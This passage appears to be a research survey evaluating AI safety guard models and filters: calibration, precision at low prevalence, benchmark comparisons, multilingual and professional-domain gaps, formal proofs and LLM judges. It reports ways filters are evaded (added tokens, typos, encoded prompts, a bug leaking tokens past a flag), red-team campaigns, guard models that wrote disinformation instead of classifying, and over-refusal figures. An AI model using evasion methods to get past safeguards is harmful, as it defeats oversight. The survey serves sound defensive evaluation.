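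An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a cause of miscalibration that also affects how well output filters work. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every answer with a blank space, and asked the Llama Guard models to judge the answer. A blank answer can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 gave an average 62.9% probability of "safe" when the prompt was safe and only 16.4% when it was unsafe. It was partly judging the prompt instead of the answer. An output filter that does this will block some good refusals, and it is a less independent second layer than it appears.

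Some corrections to a model's scores are easy to apply but unreliable. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which moves overconfident scores towards 50%. Because this preserves the order of the scores, it can't improve the trade-off between recall and false positives. Liu and colleagues fitted the constant on one small dataset and applied it to the others. Llama Guard 3's average error on prompts stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also measured a model's bias on an empty input and corrected for it. On prompts, this helped most of the models a little but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%.

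Later guard models have sometimes done better. The label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had an error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. It found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but that their confidence was less reliable. It also counted wrong verdicts made with over 90% confidence. These are a particular problem in a system that sends doubtful cases to a person, because nobody will review them.

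Good ranking may be enough for that purpose. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to estimate whether a guard model's verdict is right. On 13 unfamiliar datasets, even the best pairing of the two models had a calibration error of about 21 percentage points, so its estimates are poor probabilities. But they separated right verdicts from wrong ones well. An operator with enough staff to review 500 verdicts a day could use them to select the 500 with the lowest estimates.

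Choosing a threshold in advance is hard because scores shift between datasets. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for image classifiers to give 5% false positives on one benchmark's training set. Two methods averaged 5.1% and 6.0% on the same benchmark's test set, but 19.5% and 17.4% on a different benchmark. *UniGuard* chose a confidence threshold at which its uncalibrated model would decide 80% of cases itself and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three unseen benchmarks, the model decided only 34–42% of cases, which would have left about three-fifths for review instead of the planned one-fifth.

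Perfect calibration on a test set no longer holds when the share of harmful texts changes. If half the texts in a test are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means that harmful texts receive that score nine times as often as harmless ones. In a product where 1% of texts are harmful, there are 99 harmless texts for each harmful one, so the odds that a text with that score is harmful become 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance.

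### Precision when harm is rare

The same arithmetic applies to a filter's verdicts. Suppose that a product receives N texts, of which a share π is harmful. A filter with recall r blocks rπN harmful texts, and with a false positive rate of f it also blocks f(1 − π)N harmless ones. Precision is the first number divided by the total:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This example compares two filters on 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. Filter A has the recall and false positive rate that Qwen3Guard had in the 14-model benchmark, and filter B's rates are invented.

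| | Filter A: recall 84%, false positive rate 46% | Filter B: recall 80%, false positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 84 | 80 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 16 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 4,554 | about 50 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 62% |

Filter A catches four more harmful prompts and blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones. Its precision falls from 68.8% on the benchmark to 1.8% entirely because prevalence falls from 55% to 1%. About one in 55 blocked prompts would be harmful, rather than the roughly two in three a reader would expect from the benchmark.

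False alarms outnumber correct blocks when the false positive rate f is larger than rπ/(1 − π), where r is recall and π is prevalence. For rare harms, this limit is close to recall times prevalence. At 80% recall and 1% prevalence, the false positive rate has to stay below about 0.8% for most blocks to be correct, and filter B's does. But if only one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, as might be true of requests about building weapons, even filter B would have a precision of 1.6%.

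An operator can make a flag less disruptive to the user by passing flagged prompts to a second, more careful filter, as OpenAI does in biology. If that filter caught 95% of the harmful prompts sent to it and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, filter B followed by the second filter would block 76 harmful prompts and two or three harmless ones. This calculation is optimistic because a harmless prompt that one filter wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by the next.

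The formula requires the prevalence, π, which operators often can only guess. At 1% prevalence, people would have to read 1,000 randomly chosen prompts to find about ten harmful ones. Measuring recall on live traffic is just as laborious, because the misses are scattered among thousands of prompts that the filter passed. Evaluators therefore have good reason to measure recall on collections of harmful prompts and the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, then combine the two with several plausible values of π.

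### How much a perfect score proves

Collections of harmful prompts are often small, so a filter may catch every prompt in one and still miss others. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

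A filter that caught all 103 HarmBench prompts in the 14-model benchmark could still miss up to 2.9% of similar prompts. This bound assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the filter will receive. It is of little use against an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets through, because those prompts are not a random sample.

The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.

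### The Artificial Analysis comparison

The comparison Artificial Analysis published in June 2026 used 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It measured F1, recall, specificity and the delay each model adds.

| Dataset | Prompts scored | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Prompts typed into a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic |
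| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with dangerous-sounding words and 200 unsafe ones |

The headline figure is the simple average of the three F1 scores. Equal weighting stops ToxicChat from dominating, but it also makes one XSTest prompt count for about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. F1 also depends on prevalence, so a filter with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate on both datasets would have an F1 of about 0.56 on ToxicChat and 0.89 on XSTest. The separate recall and specificity figures are more useful to a buyer, especially those for ToxicChat, whose prompts came from real users.

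Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard model is best. It suggests that clinical tools and child-safety systems should favour recall, while social platforms and creative tools should favour specificity and accept a few misses. The comparison covers only prompts, so it does not measure how well the models would work as output filters.

To measure delay, the testers sent each model the same 450 prompts one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests, and recorded the time to a full response. They ran all the models on the same class of NVIDIA chips except OpenAI's moderation service, which they could reach only through OpenAI's servers, so its time isn't strictly comparable. Delays may well be longer in a busy product, which handles many requests at once.

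NVIDIA partnered on the comparison, which included several of its own guard models. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently, and it published every prompt it used so that others can repeat the work. NVIDIA's models, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard ran with their developers' own instructions or templates. gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma need a policy from the user, so the testers wrote one broad policy for each. The policy for ShieldGemma went beyond the four categories that Google advertises for it. The testers had to write some policy, and their choice isn't evidence of bias, but the scores of these three families partly reflect how well the testers' wording matched the datasets' labels.

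### Crediting the filter only with harm it prevents

Recall counts every harmful prompt that a filter blocks, including those that the main model would have refused anyway. To measure what a filter adds, a tester runs the same harmful prompts through the main model with and without the filter and compares the shares of unsafe answers. The difference counts only prompts that the filter blocked and the model would have answered harmfully.

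*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* provides this comparison for five main models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries. The queries cover topics like covert poisoning and lethal doses, often in the language of a clinician or forensic scientist. OpenAI's moderation service, used as an input filter, blocked 46% of them. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Main model | Unsafe answers without a filter | Unsafe answers with OpenAI's moderation | Share of unsafe answers prevented |
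|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Med-V1 | 11.0% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 34.0% | 45% |

Every row uses the same filter and queries, but the share of unsafe answers prevented ranges from essentially none to nearly half. With Llama 3.1, the filter blocked 506 queries but prevented essentially no unsafe answers, because it caught obvious requests that the model already refused. Blocking 46% of these queries at random would have prevented about 46% of the unsafe answers, so on this measure OpenAI's service did no better than chance, and it did much worse with three of the models. However, random blocking would also stop 46% of harmless questions, while OpenAI's service stopped at most 0.2%.

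Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest version, was far more effective at preventing harm, reducing unsafe answers to 0.1% or less for all five models. But it also replaced nearly all of Llama 3.1's responses with a standard refusal. Llama 3.1's score on the study's scale for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3, because the refusal doesn't advise someone who asks about an overdose to seek help.

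The study took its 1,000 harmless questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset. Its detailed account gives ShieldGemma 2B a lower false positive rate than Llama Guard, 1.3% against 6.4%, but a summary table in the same paper gives 5.3% and 7.4%. That table also lists ShieldGemma's recall as 98.5%, but the count beside it, 1,044 out of 1,100, works out to 94.9%.

The discrepancy is minor for Llama Guard, but it changes the conclusion for ShieldGemma. If 1% of a medical chatbot's queries were dangerous and recall were 98.5%, ShieldGemma's precision would be about 43% with the lower false positive rate and 16% with the higher one, compared with 12–13% for Llama Guard. At 43%, ShieldGemma would be the obvious choice, but at 16% it would be only slightly better than Llama Guard.

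Combining these results helps show whether a filter is worth having. If 100 of 10,000 medical queries are dangerous and Llama 3.1 is the main model, adding Llama Guard would prevent one or two unsafe answers and block 630 to 730 harmless questions. With OpenBioLLM as the main model, it would prevent about 62 unsafe answers while still blocking 630 to 730 harmless questions. A hospital could reasonably reject the filter for Llama 3.1 but insist on it for OpenBioLLM.

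GPT-5 mini graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 200, so differences of a point or two may come from grading errors. Exam questions may be easier to recognise as harmless than the questions clinicians type. The paper's examples of wrongly blocked queries include one about which drugs relieve respiratory distress in dying patients.

Sharma and colleagues used the same method to measure what each layer of their own system contributed. On prompts sampled from attacks by human testers, the attack success rate was about 14% with Claude's training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier added as well. Testing the full system also exposed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. One apparent jailbreak succeeded because an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words)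 after the output classifier had flagged the text.

### Refusals and costs on live traffic

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements from real traffic. The classifiers it measured cover a narrow set of severe harms, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the rates are much lower than one would expect from a general safety filter.

The first system Sharma and colleagues tested would have been impractical to release because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours attacking the system. No attack they reported got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

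The team then improved the method and reset the thresholds. With the same rules, the false positive rate on Claude.ai fell to about 1.74%. With smaller classifiers and a narrower set of rules about chemical weapons, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points over an unguarded model. That is about 19 additional refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the increase as not statistically significant. By applying costs per token to sampled queries, the team estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

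The 4,700 hours of attacks and the 0.38 points therefore describe different systems. The evidence that the practical system is strong comes from an automated test, in which it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This result is impressive, but a fixed set of attacks is an easier test than hundreds of people looking for a weakness.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. The "last generation" system judges prompts and answers separately. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt, which helps when an attacker has asked the model to write in code. The two-stage system screens everything with a small classifier and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the production system, a probe does the first screening. A probe is a very small classifier that reads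 the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model has already computed while processing the text, so it adds almost no computation.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of live queries refused | Serious weaknesses found / attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
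| Production | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a production refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", an 87% drop from the original system. The figure comes from a shadow deployment on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a filter scores live traffic but does not act on its verdicts.

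The 87% reduction is hard to justify because it compares the share of queries refused, 0.05%, with an earlier 0.38% increase in refused conversations. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same classifier would produce a higher rate per conversation. Within the 2026 comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third from the last generation, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the production one. The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

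The 0.05% is also the share of all queries that the system flagged, whether harmful or not. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but precision is still unknown. Suppose 100 in every million queries were real attempts to get help with such weapons and the filter caught 90 of them. It would flag 500 queries, 410 of them harmless, for a precision of 18%. With fewer real attempts, precision would be even lower. Anthropic could estimate precision fairly cheaply by having people label a sample of the flagged queries, though recall would still be difficult to measure.

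Even if only one query in 2,000 is refused on average, a chemist could run into the filter regularly while most people never see it. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

These results also illustrate how a threshold can produce a different refusal rate after release. Cunningham and colleagues set both the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but the last-generation system's was nearly twice as high.

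The production system had 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attack queries and the last generation had 0.019, but both rates are based on very few weaknesses. If the production system were as weak as the last generation, testers would expect to find three or four weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The improvement is probably real, because the exchange classifier and the two-stage system also had lower rates than the last generation, but its size is very uncertain.

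Google reduces cost in a similar way. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has put probes of this kind into Gemini products. The researchers also tested a system that passes a prompt when the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it when the score is above an upper one. When the score falls in between, Gemini classifies the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role, the system had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. This error can't be compared with Anthropic's refusal rates because it is the weighted sum used to set the thresholds, measured on test sets that include harmless prompts chosen because they resemble attacks.

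## Whether scores hold on unfamiliar wording, languages and professions

Users send prompts that testers did not anticipate. They write in other languages, ask about specialised work, and sometimes reword a request to get it past the filter. One leading guard model caught about 90% of harmful prompts from public datasets but only about a third of newly written ones.

### Why a good score may not carry over

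A filter's training data may include the test items, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers can copy public benchmarks into training data without realising it, and a model trained on a prompt and its label can reproduce the label without detecting the harm.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used attack detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which appeared after the detector's release. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. However, JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are direct requests for harmful content, so a detector trained to spot manipulative instructions could miss all of them without having memorised anything.

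A filter may also react to individual words. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its own model raised false alarms on harmless, often figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". *Safety Reconstructed* measured the effect on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. IBM's Granite model flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma flagged none, but any filter that rarely flags anything will do well on a set with no harmful prompts. A filter that relies on certain words can also miss harmful requests that avoid them.

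The filter may never have been trained on the relevant harm. A model trained on hate speech and violence is unlikely to recognise a forged court filing.

Any of these problems could cause a lower score on new prompts. To isolate contamination, a tester could write new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones. A drop on those would suggest memorisation, while a drop only on new kinds of prompts would suggest gaps in coverage or reliance on surface words.

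### Public prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Most of the new prompts were harmful requests presented as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

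Young concludes that every model did substantially worse on new prompts. But accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that passes nearly everything will therefore be much more accurate on the public set.

The last two columns below remove this effect by counting only harmful prompts. They are calculated from Young's totals, with ranges because the study does not report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model passed.

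| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

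Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points because the mix of harmful and harmless prompts differed between the two sets. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it caught, was about the same in both. The three strongest models did get worse, and Qwen3Guard lost more than half its recall. These calculations assume 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Those counts fit the published accuracies, but they total 1,445, while the study's listed sources add up to 1,545.

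The cause of the decline is less certain. Young suggests contamination but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also better disguised than the public ones, which could explain some of the decline. In one example, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access a client's database. A real vendor might ask the same question, and many safety policies would allow it. Young also counts JailbreakBench as public, whereas *GuardNet* counts it as unseen. Both can be right, because whether a prompt is new to a model depends on when the model was trained.

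Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points on new prompts. A small drop is not enough to recommend a filter, since one that decided by coin toss would show no drop. Granite may have caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard did, but it passed only 65.7% of the harmless prompts, while Qwen3Guard passed 91.2%.

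Two models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Their answers included disinformation articles and scripts for deceiving people. Young found these answers with an automated search for long, conversational replies and checked a sample by hand. He warns that this behavior could turn a filter into a source of harmful text. A product that uses only the filter's label would discard the text but still need a rule for replies that contain no verdict.

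That rule can greatly affect the results. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, which suggests that over a third received no readable verdict. Young counted these as errors. A product that instead blocked every prompt without a readable verdict would stop 87.5% of harmful prompts, but also about 34% of harmless ones.

The wording of the tester's instructions also affects the results. Young ran five models with seven sets of instructions, and ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. Qwen3Guard was the steadiest of the five but also had the largest drop on new prompts, which does not fit Young's suggestion that steadiness may be a sign of good generalisation.

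### Altered and disguised text

A tester can also change only the form of a harmful prompt. Because the request stays the same, any fall in recall is easier to interpret.

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guard models on altered prompts. The changes ranged from typing errors and disguised keywords to deliberate attacks. Simple changes evaded most of the models, and adding a single token deceived them 44.5% of the time on average. If that figure applies to prompts that a filter would otherwise catch, adding the token would reduce a filter's recall from 90% to about 50%. The average does not show how much the models differed. Typing errors are especially concerning because ordinary users make them without trying to evade anything.

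In their PolyGuard benchmark, also known as GuardSet-X, Kang and colleagues selected harmful texts that five strong guard models had all caught, then modified them to evade detection. On average across eight fields, 92.8% of the modified texts got past Granite Guardian 5B, but only 19.8% got past WildGuard. The other three models missed between 64.5% and 77.6%. A test using only the original texts would not have revealed these differences, because all five models caught every one of those texts.

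Disguising the prompt can affect an output filter too. In *TRACE*, when attackers encoded their prompts, two of the strongest guard models had F1 scores of only 35% and 30% when classifying the main models' final answers.

### The same request in eight languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested three generations of Llama Guard on requests for misinformation. They collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and rewrote them as 440 requests for articles, such as one claiming that a country's vaccine causes infertility. They translated the requests into eight languages and inserted names associated with 195 countries. They then ran 669,280 prompts from the resulting dataset, GlobalLies, through the filters. The table gives the share each filter flagged, newest first.

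| Language | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 46.7% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| English | 42.6% | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| Nepali | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| French | 37.8% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| Turkish | 33.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Farsi | 31.9% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Igbo | 9.1% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the English prompts but only 9.1% of the Igbo ones. The requests were the same, so topic can't explain the gap. Poor translation is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers translated the requests by hand and outside speakers judged 98.6% of a sample of the inserted Igbo names correct.

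Khan and colleagues suggest that the filters had too little training data in lower-resource languages, which have relatively little digital text. That is plausible for Igbo, but it doesn't explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged Nepali prompts about as often as English ones, and Urdu prompts more often.

These flag rates also understate how well the filters apply their own policies. Khan and colleagues expected a filter to flag every prompt, but many of the requests fit none of Llama Guard's categories, such as one for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. The researchers attribute the large increase between Llama Guard 2 and 3 mainly to a new defamation category. The low rate in English therefore partly reflects policy, but policy does not explain the Igbo result, because Llama Guard 3 has the same policy in every language.

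GlobalLies has no harmless requests, so a high flag rate doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Llama Guard 3 may have been better at recognising misinformation in Urdu, or it may have been more likely to flag any Urdu text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a filter's unsafe score. That could inflate the rates for Urdu and Arabic, although Farsi uses a similar script and had a lower rate than English. Testing Llama Guard 3 on matched harmless requests in each language would help distinguish these explanations.

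How much a weak filter matters depends on how often the main model complies with harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with requests for misinformation less often in Igbo than in the other languages, which would partly make up for a weak filter. Llama 3.3 70B complied with more than 97% of the Nepali requests, so a filter that flagged 42% of them would still let most of the false articles through.

Developers can't easily collect labelled examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) presents a filter meant to cover 100 languages after training on only 13. Its developers group similar languages, choose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, and translate the training data into those. This may work well, but a good average score would not rule out another case like Igbo, so each language needs a separate score.

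The tests are often translations. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a benchmark of roughly 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages, translated from English. Such a test can show whether a filter recognises a familiar harm in another language, but it will usually miss slurs, scams and rumours that don't exist in English. Khan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with claims that had circulated locally.

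The language of the policy can also affect scores. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026), published by Mozilla.ai, describes an evaluation of 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum. Native speakers scored chatbot responses in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, and the project turned recurring failures into filter policies. The filters gave different scores when the same policy was written in Farsi instead of English. They also approved factual claims they could not check, such as whether a charity existed. Referring an asylum seeker to a nonexistent charity could be seriously harmful even if nothing in the wording looks unsafe.

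### Finance, law and other professions

Professional text creates a similar problem, because a harmful request may use the same vocabulary as legitimate work. Kang and colleagues built their benchmark from more than 150 policy documents, including bar association rules and reports by financial regulators. They had language models with few safeguards write texts that broke specific rules. A model then changed each text as little as possible to give it a harmless purpose, which produced equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts.

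The table shows results for six of the 19 guard models. Each finance false positive rate is the average over texts based on five policy documents.

| Model | Finance: recall | Finance: false positive rate | Law: recall | Law: false positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 83% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 48% | 49% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 46% | 66% | 67% |
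| Granite Guardian 3B | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| WildGuard | 77% | under 1% | 64% | 3% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 53% | 12% | 33% | 11% |

The legal false positive rates follow from recall and F1. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, recall r and a false positive rate of f give F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f), so

f = 2r / F1 − 1 − r

Llama Guard 2 had a recall of 0.866 and an F1 of 0.622 on legal texts, which gives a false positive rate of about 92%. The same calculation gives 88% for texts based on the Florida Bar's rules and 92% for those based on the District of Columbia Bar's. For a small set based on the Texas Bar's rules, it gives 100%, which would mean Llama Guard 2 flagged every harmless text.

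Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall on legal texts of all 19 models, but it flagged harmless legal texts slightly more often than harmful ones. Its F1 was lower than the 0.667 of a filter that flags everything. A model could behave this way if its policy treats legal or financial advice as risky in itself. The original Llama Guard had the opposite problem in finance, where it flagged no harmless texts but caught only 13.5% of the harmful ones.

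The harmless texts were deliberately difficult, so a law firm would probably see fewer false alarms on its ordinary questions. Even so, WildGuard wrongly flagged only about 3% of the same kind of legal text, so a low false-alarm rate was possible.

Other filters detected few professional harms. ShieldGemma 2B caught none of the harmful texts in finance or law, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none in finance. These results are little evidence of how well either filter detects hate speech or violence, but they would matter to a bank that expected a general safety filter to catch requests for help with fraud.

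A model with broad coverage can still miss many harmful texts in one field. Granite Guardian 3B caught 90% of harmful texts about cybersecurity but only 55% of those about writing code, and no model caught more than 56% in that field. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the policies came mostly from Western institutions and global platforms. A good score in law may therefore not carry over to another country's legal system.

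Changing the format can also change the results. On code and cybersecurity, most models did better on conversations than on single requests. On one set of finance texts, however, adding the assistant's answer reduced Llama Guard 4's recall from 61% to 31% and MD-Judge 2's from 59% to zero. The fall to zero may be due to a formatting fault rather than poor judgement, but an operator whose setup had the same fault would still have no working filter.

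### What a formal proof can establish

All the tests so far cover only a tiny sample of possible texts, so they can't rule out failures on the rest. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a classifier will flag an entire region of harmful content.

These classifiers first use a large neural network to turn a text into a list of numbers, x, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A small final layer then computes z = w·x + b, where w and b are learned in training. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

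The proof concerns only the final layer, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run 10,000 known toxic texts through the network and collect the resulting points.
2. Draw a box around the points, rotated to fit them closely. In each dimension i, the box runs from a lowest value lᵢ to a highest value uᵢ.
3. Find the lowest z in the box. Each dimension contributes separately, so the minimum uses lᵢ where wᵢ is positive and uᵢ where it is negative. This gives z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).
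4. Compare σ(z_min) with the threshold. Since σ rises whenever z rises, σ(z_min) is the lowest score in the box. If it is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise, at least one point gets through.

Suppose there are two dimensions, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and a box that runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 0 to 1 in the second. The lowest z is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the whole box is certified. If the box started at 0 in the first dimension instead, the lowest z would be −1 and the score 0.27, so the proof would fail.

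Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. None passed, whether the researchers used one box or several smaller ones. In an ordinary test, the Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful texts and wrongly flagged only three of 100 harmless ones.

A proof can fail even if no harmful text can get through, because a box may contain points that no real text produces. Here, though, the researchers found that some of the known toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds. A single box around all the points must include these misses, so its proof was bound to fail. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same problem.

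The researchers also tried a less strict method. They fitted one or more bell curves to the points and calculated what share of the modelled distribution scored above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but also raised its false positive rate in the ordinary test from 6% to 59%.

These percentages depend on how well the bell curves describe the points, so they aren't a reliable ranking of the classifiers. GPT-2 had the highest percentage despite being the worst of the three at separating harmful from harmless texts in the ordinary test.

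Even a successful proof would not be a guarantee about text in general, because it would cover only a region of the network's internal numbers and would not show that every toxic text falls in that region. When the researchers drew a single box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 toxic texts and checked it against 100 others from the same dataset, only 23 fell inside, so a proof for that box would not have covered the other 77. The study also covers only toxicity, and its method cannot turn a failing point back into a prompt that a developer could examine.

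## How reliable LLM judges are as measuring instruments

Researchers test LLM judges much as they test filters, by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels. They also check whether a judge gives the same verdict when it evaluates the same answer again, and whether it agrees with other judges. A judge that matches human labels well on one set of answers can do much worse when only the style of the answers changes.

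### From an answer to a verdict

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe a judge as a function with several inputs: the text to judge, the criteria, the type of task (rating one text or comparing several) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, label or ranking, and may add an explanation. In safety testing, a judge often rates one answer at a time, as follows:

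1. The tester writes instructions, a policy and a rating scale.
2. Software inserts the user's prompt and the answer into this template.
3. The judge generates a reply, often with reasoning before the rating.
4. A parser, a short piece of code, extracts the rating from the reply.
5. If the scale has more than two levels, the tester applies a cut-off to get "harmful" or "safe".

The policy causes errors when it leaves a question open, such as whether an answer is harmful if the model tries to help with a crime but gives instructions that would not work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audits safety judges against human labels, counts such answers as harmful because the model complied. A judge instructed to look for practical danger would mark them safe. Even a clear definition may not prevent these errors, because judges often follow their own understanding of a criterion instead of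 the definition in the prompt, according to research that Chehbouni and colleagues cite.

A judge's rating errors matter most near the cut-off. The audit's human labellers rated answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. A judge that gives a 2 instead of a 3 changes the label from harmful to not harmful, but the larger error of giving a 3 instead of a 5 leaves the label unchanged.

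A parser that reads only a judge's score would not detect a contradiction between that score and the judge's written reasoning. In early tests on one benchmark for *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often returned a score that did not match its reasoning, and they used Claude Opus 4.5 for that benchmark instead.

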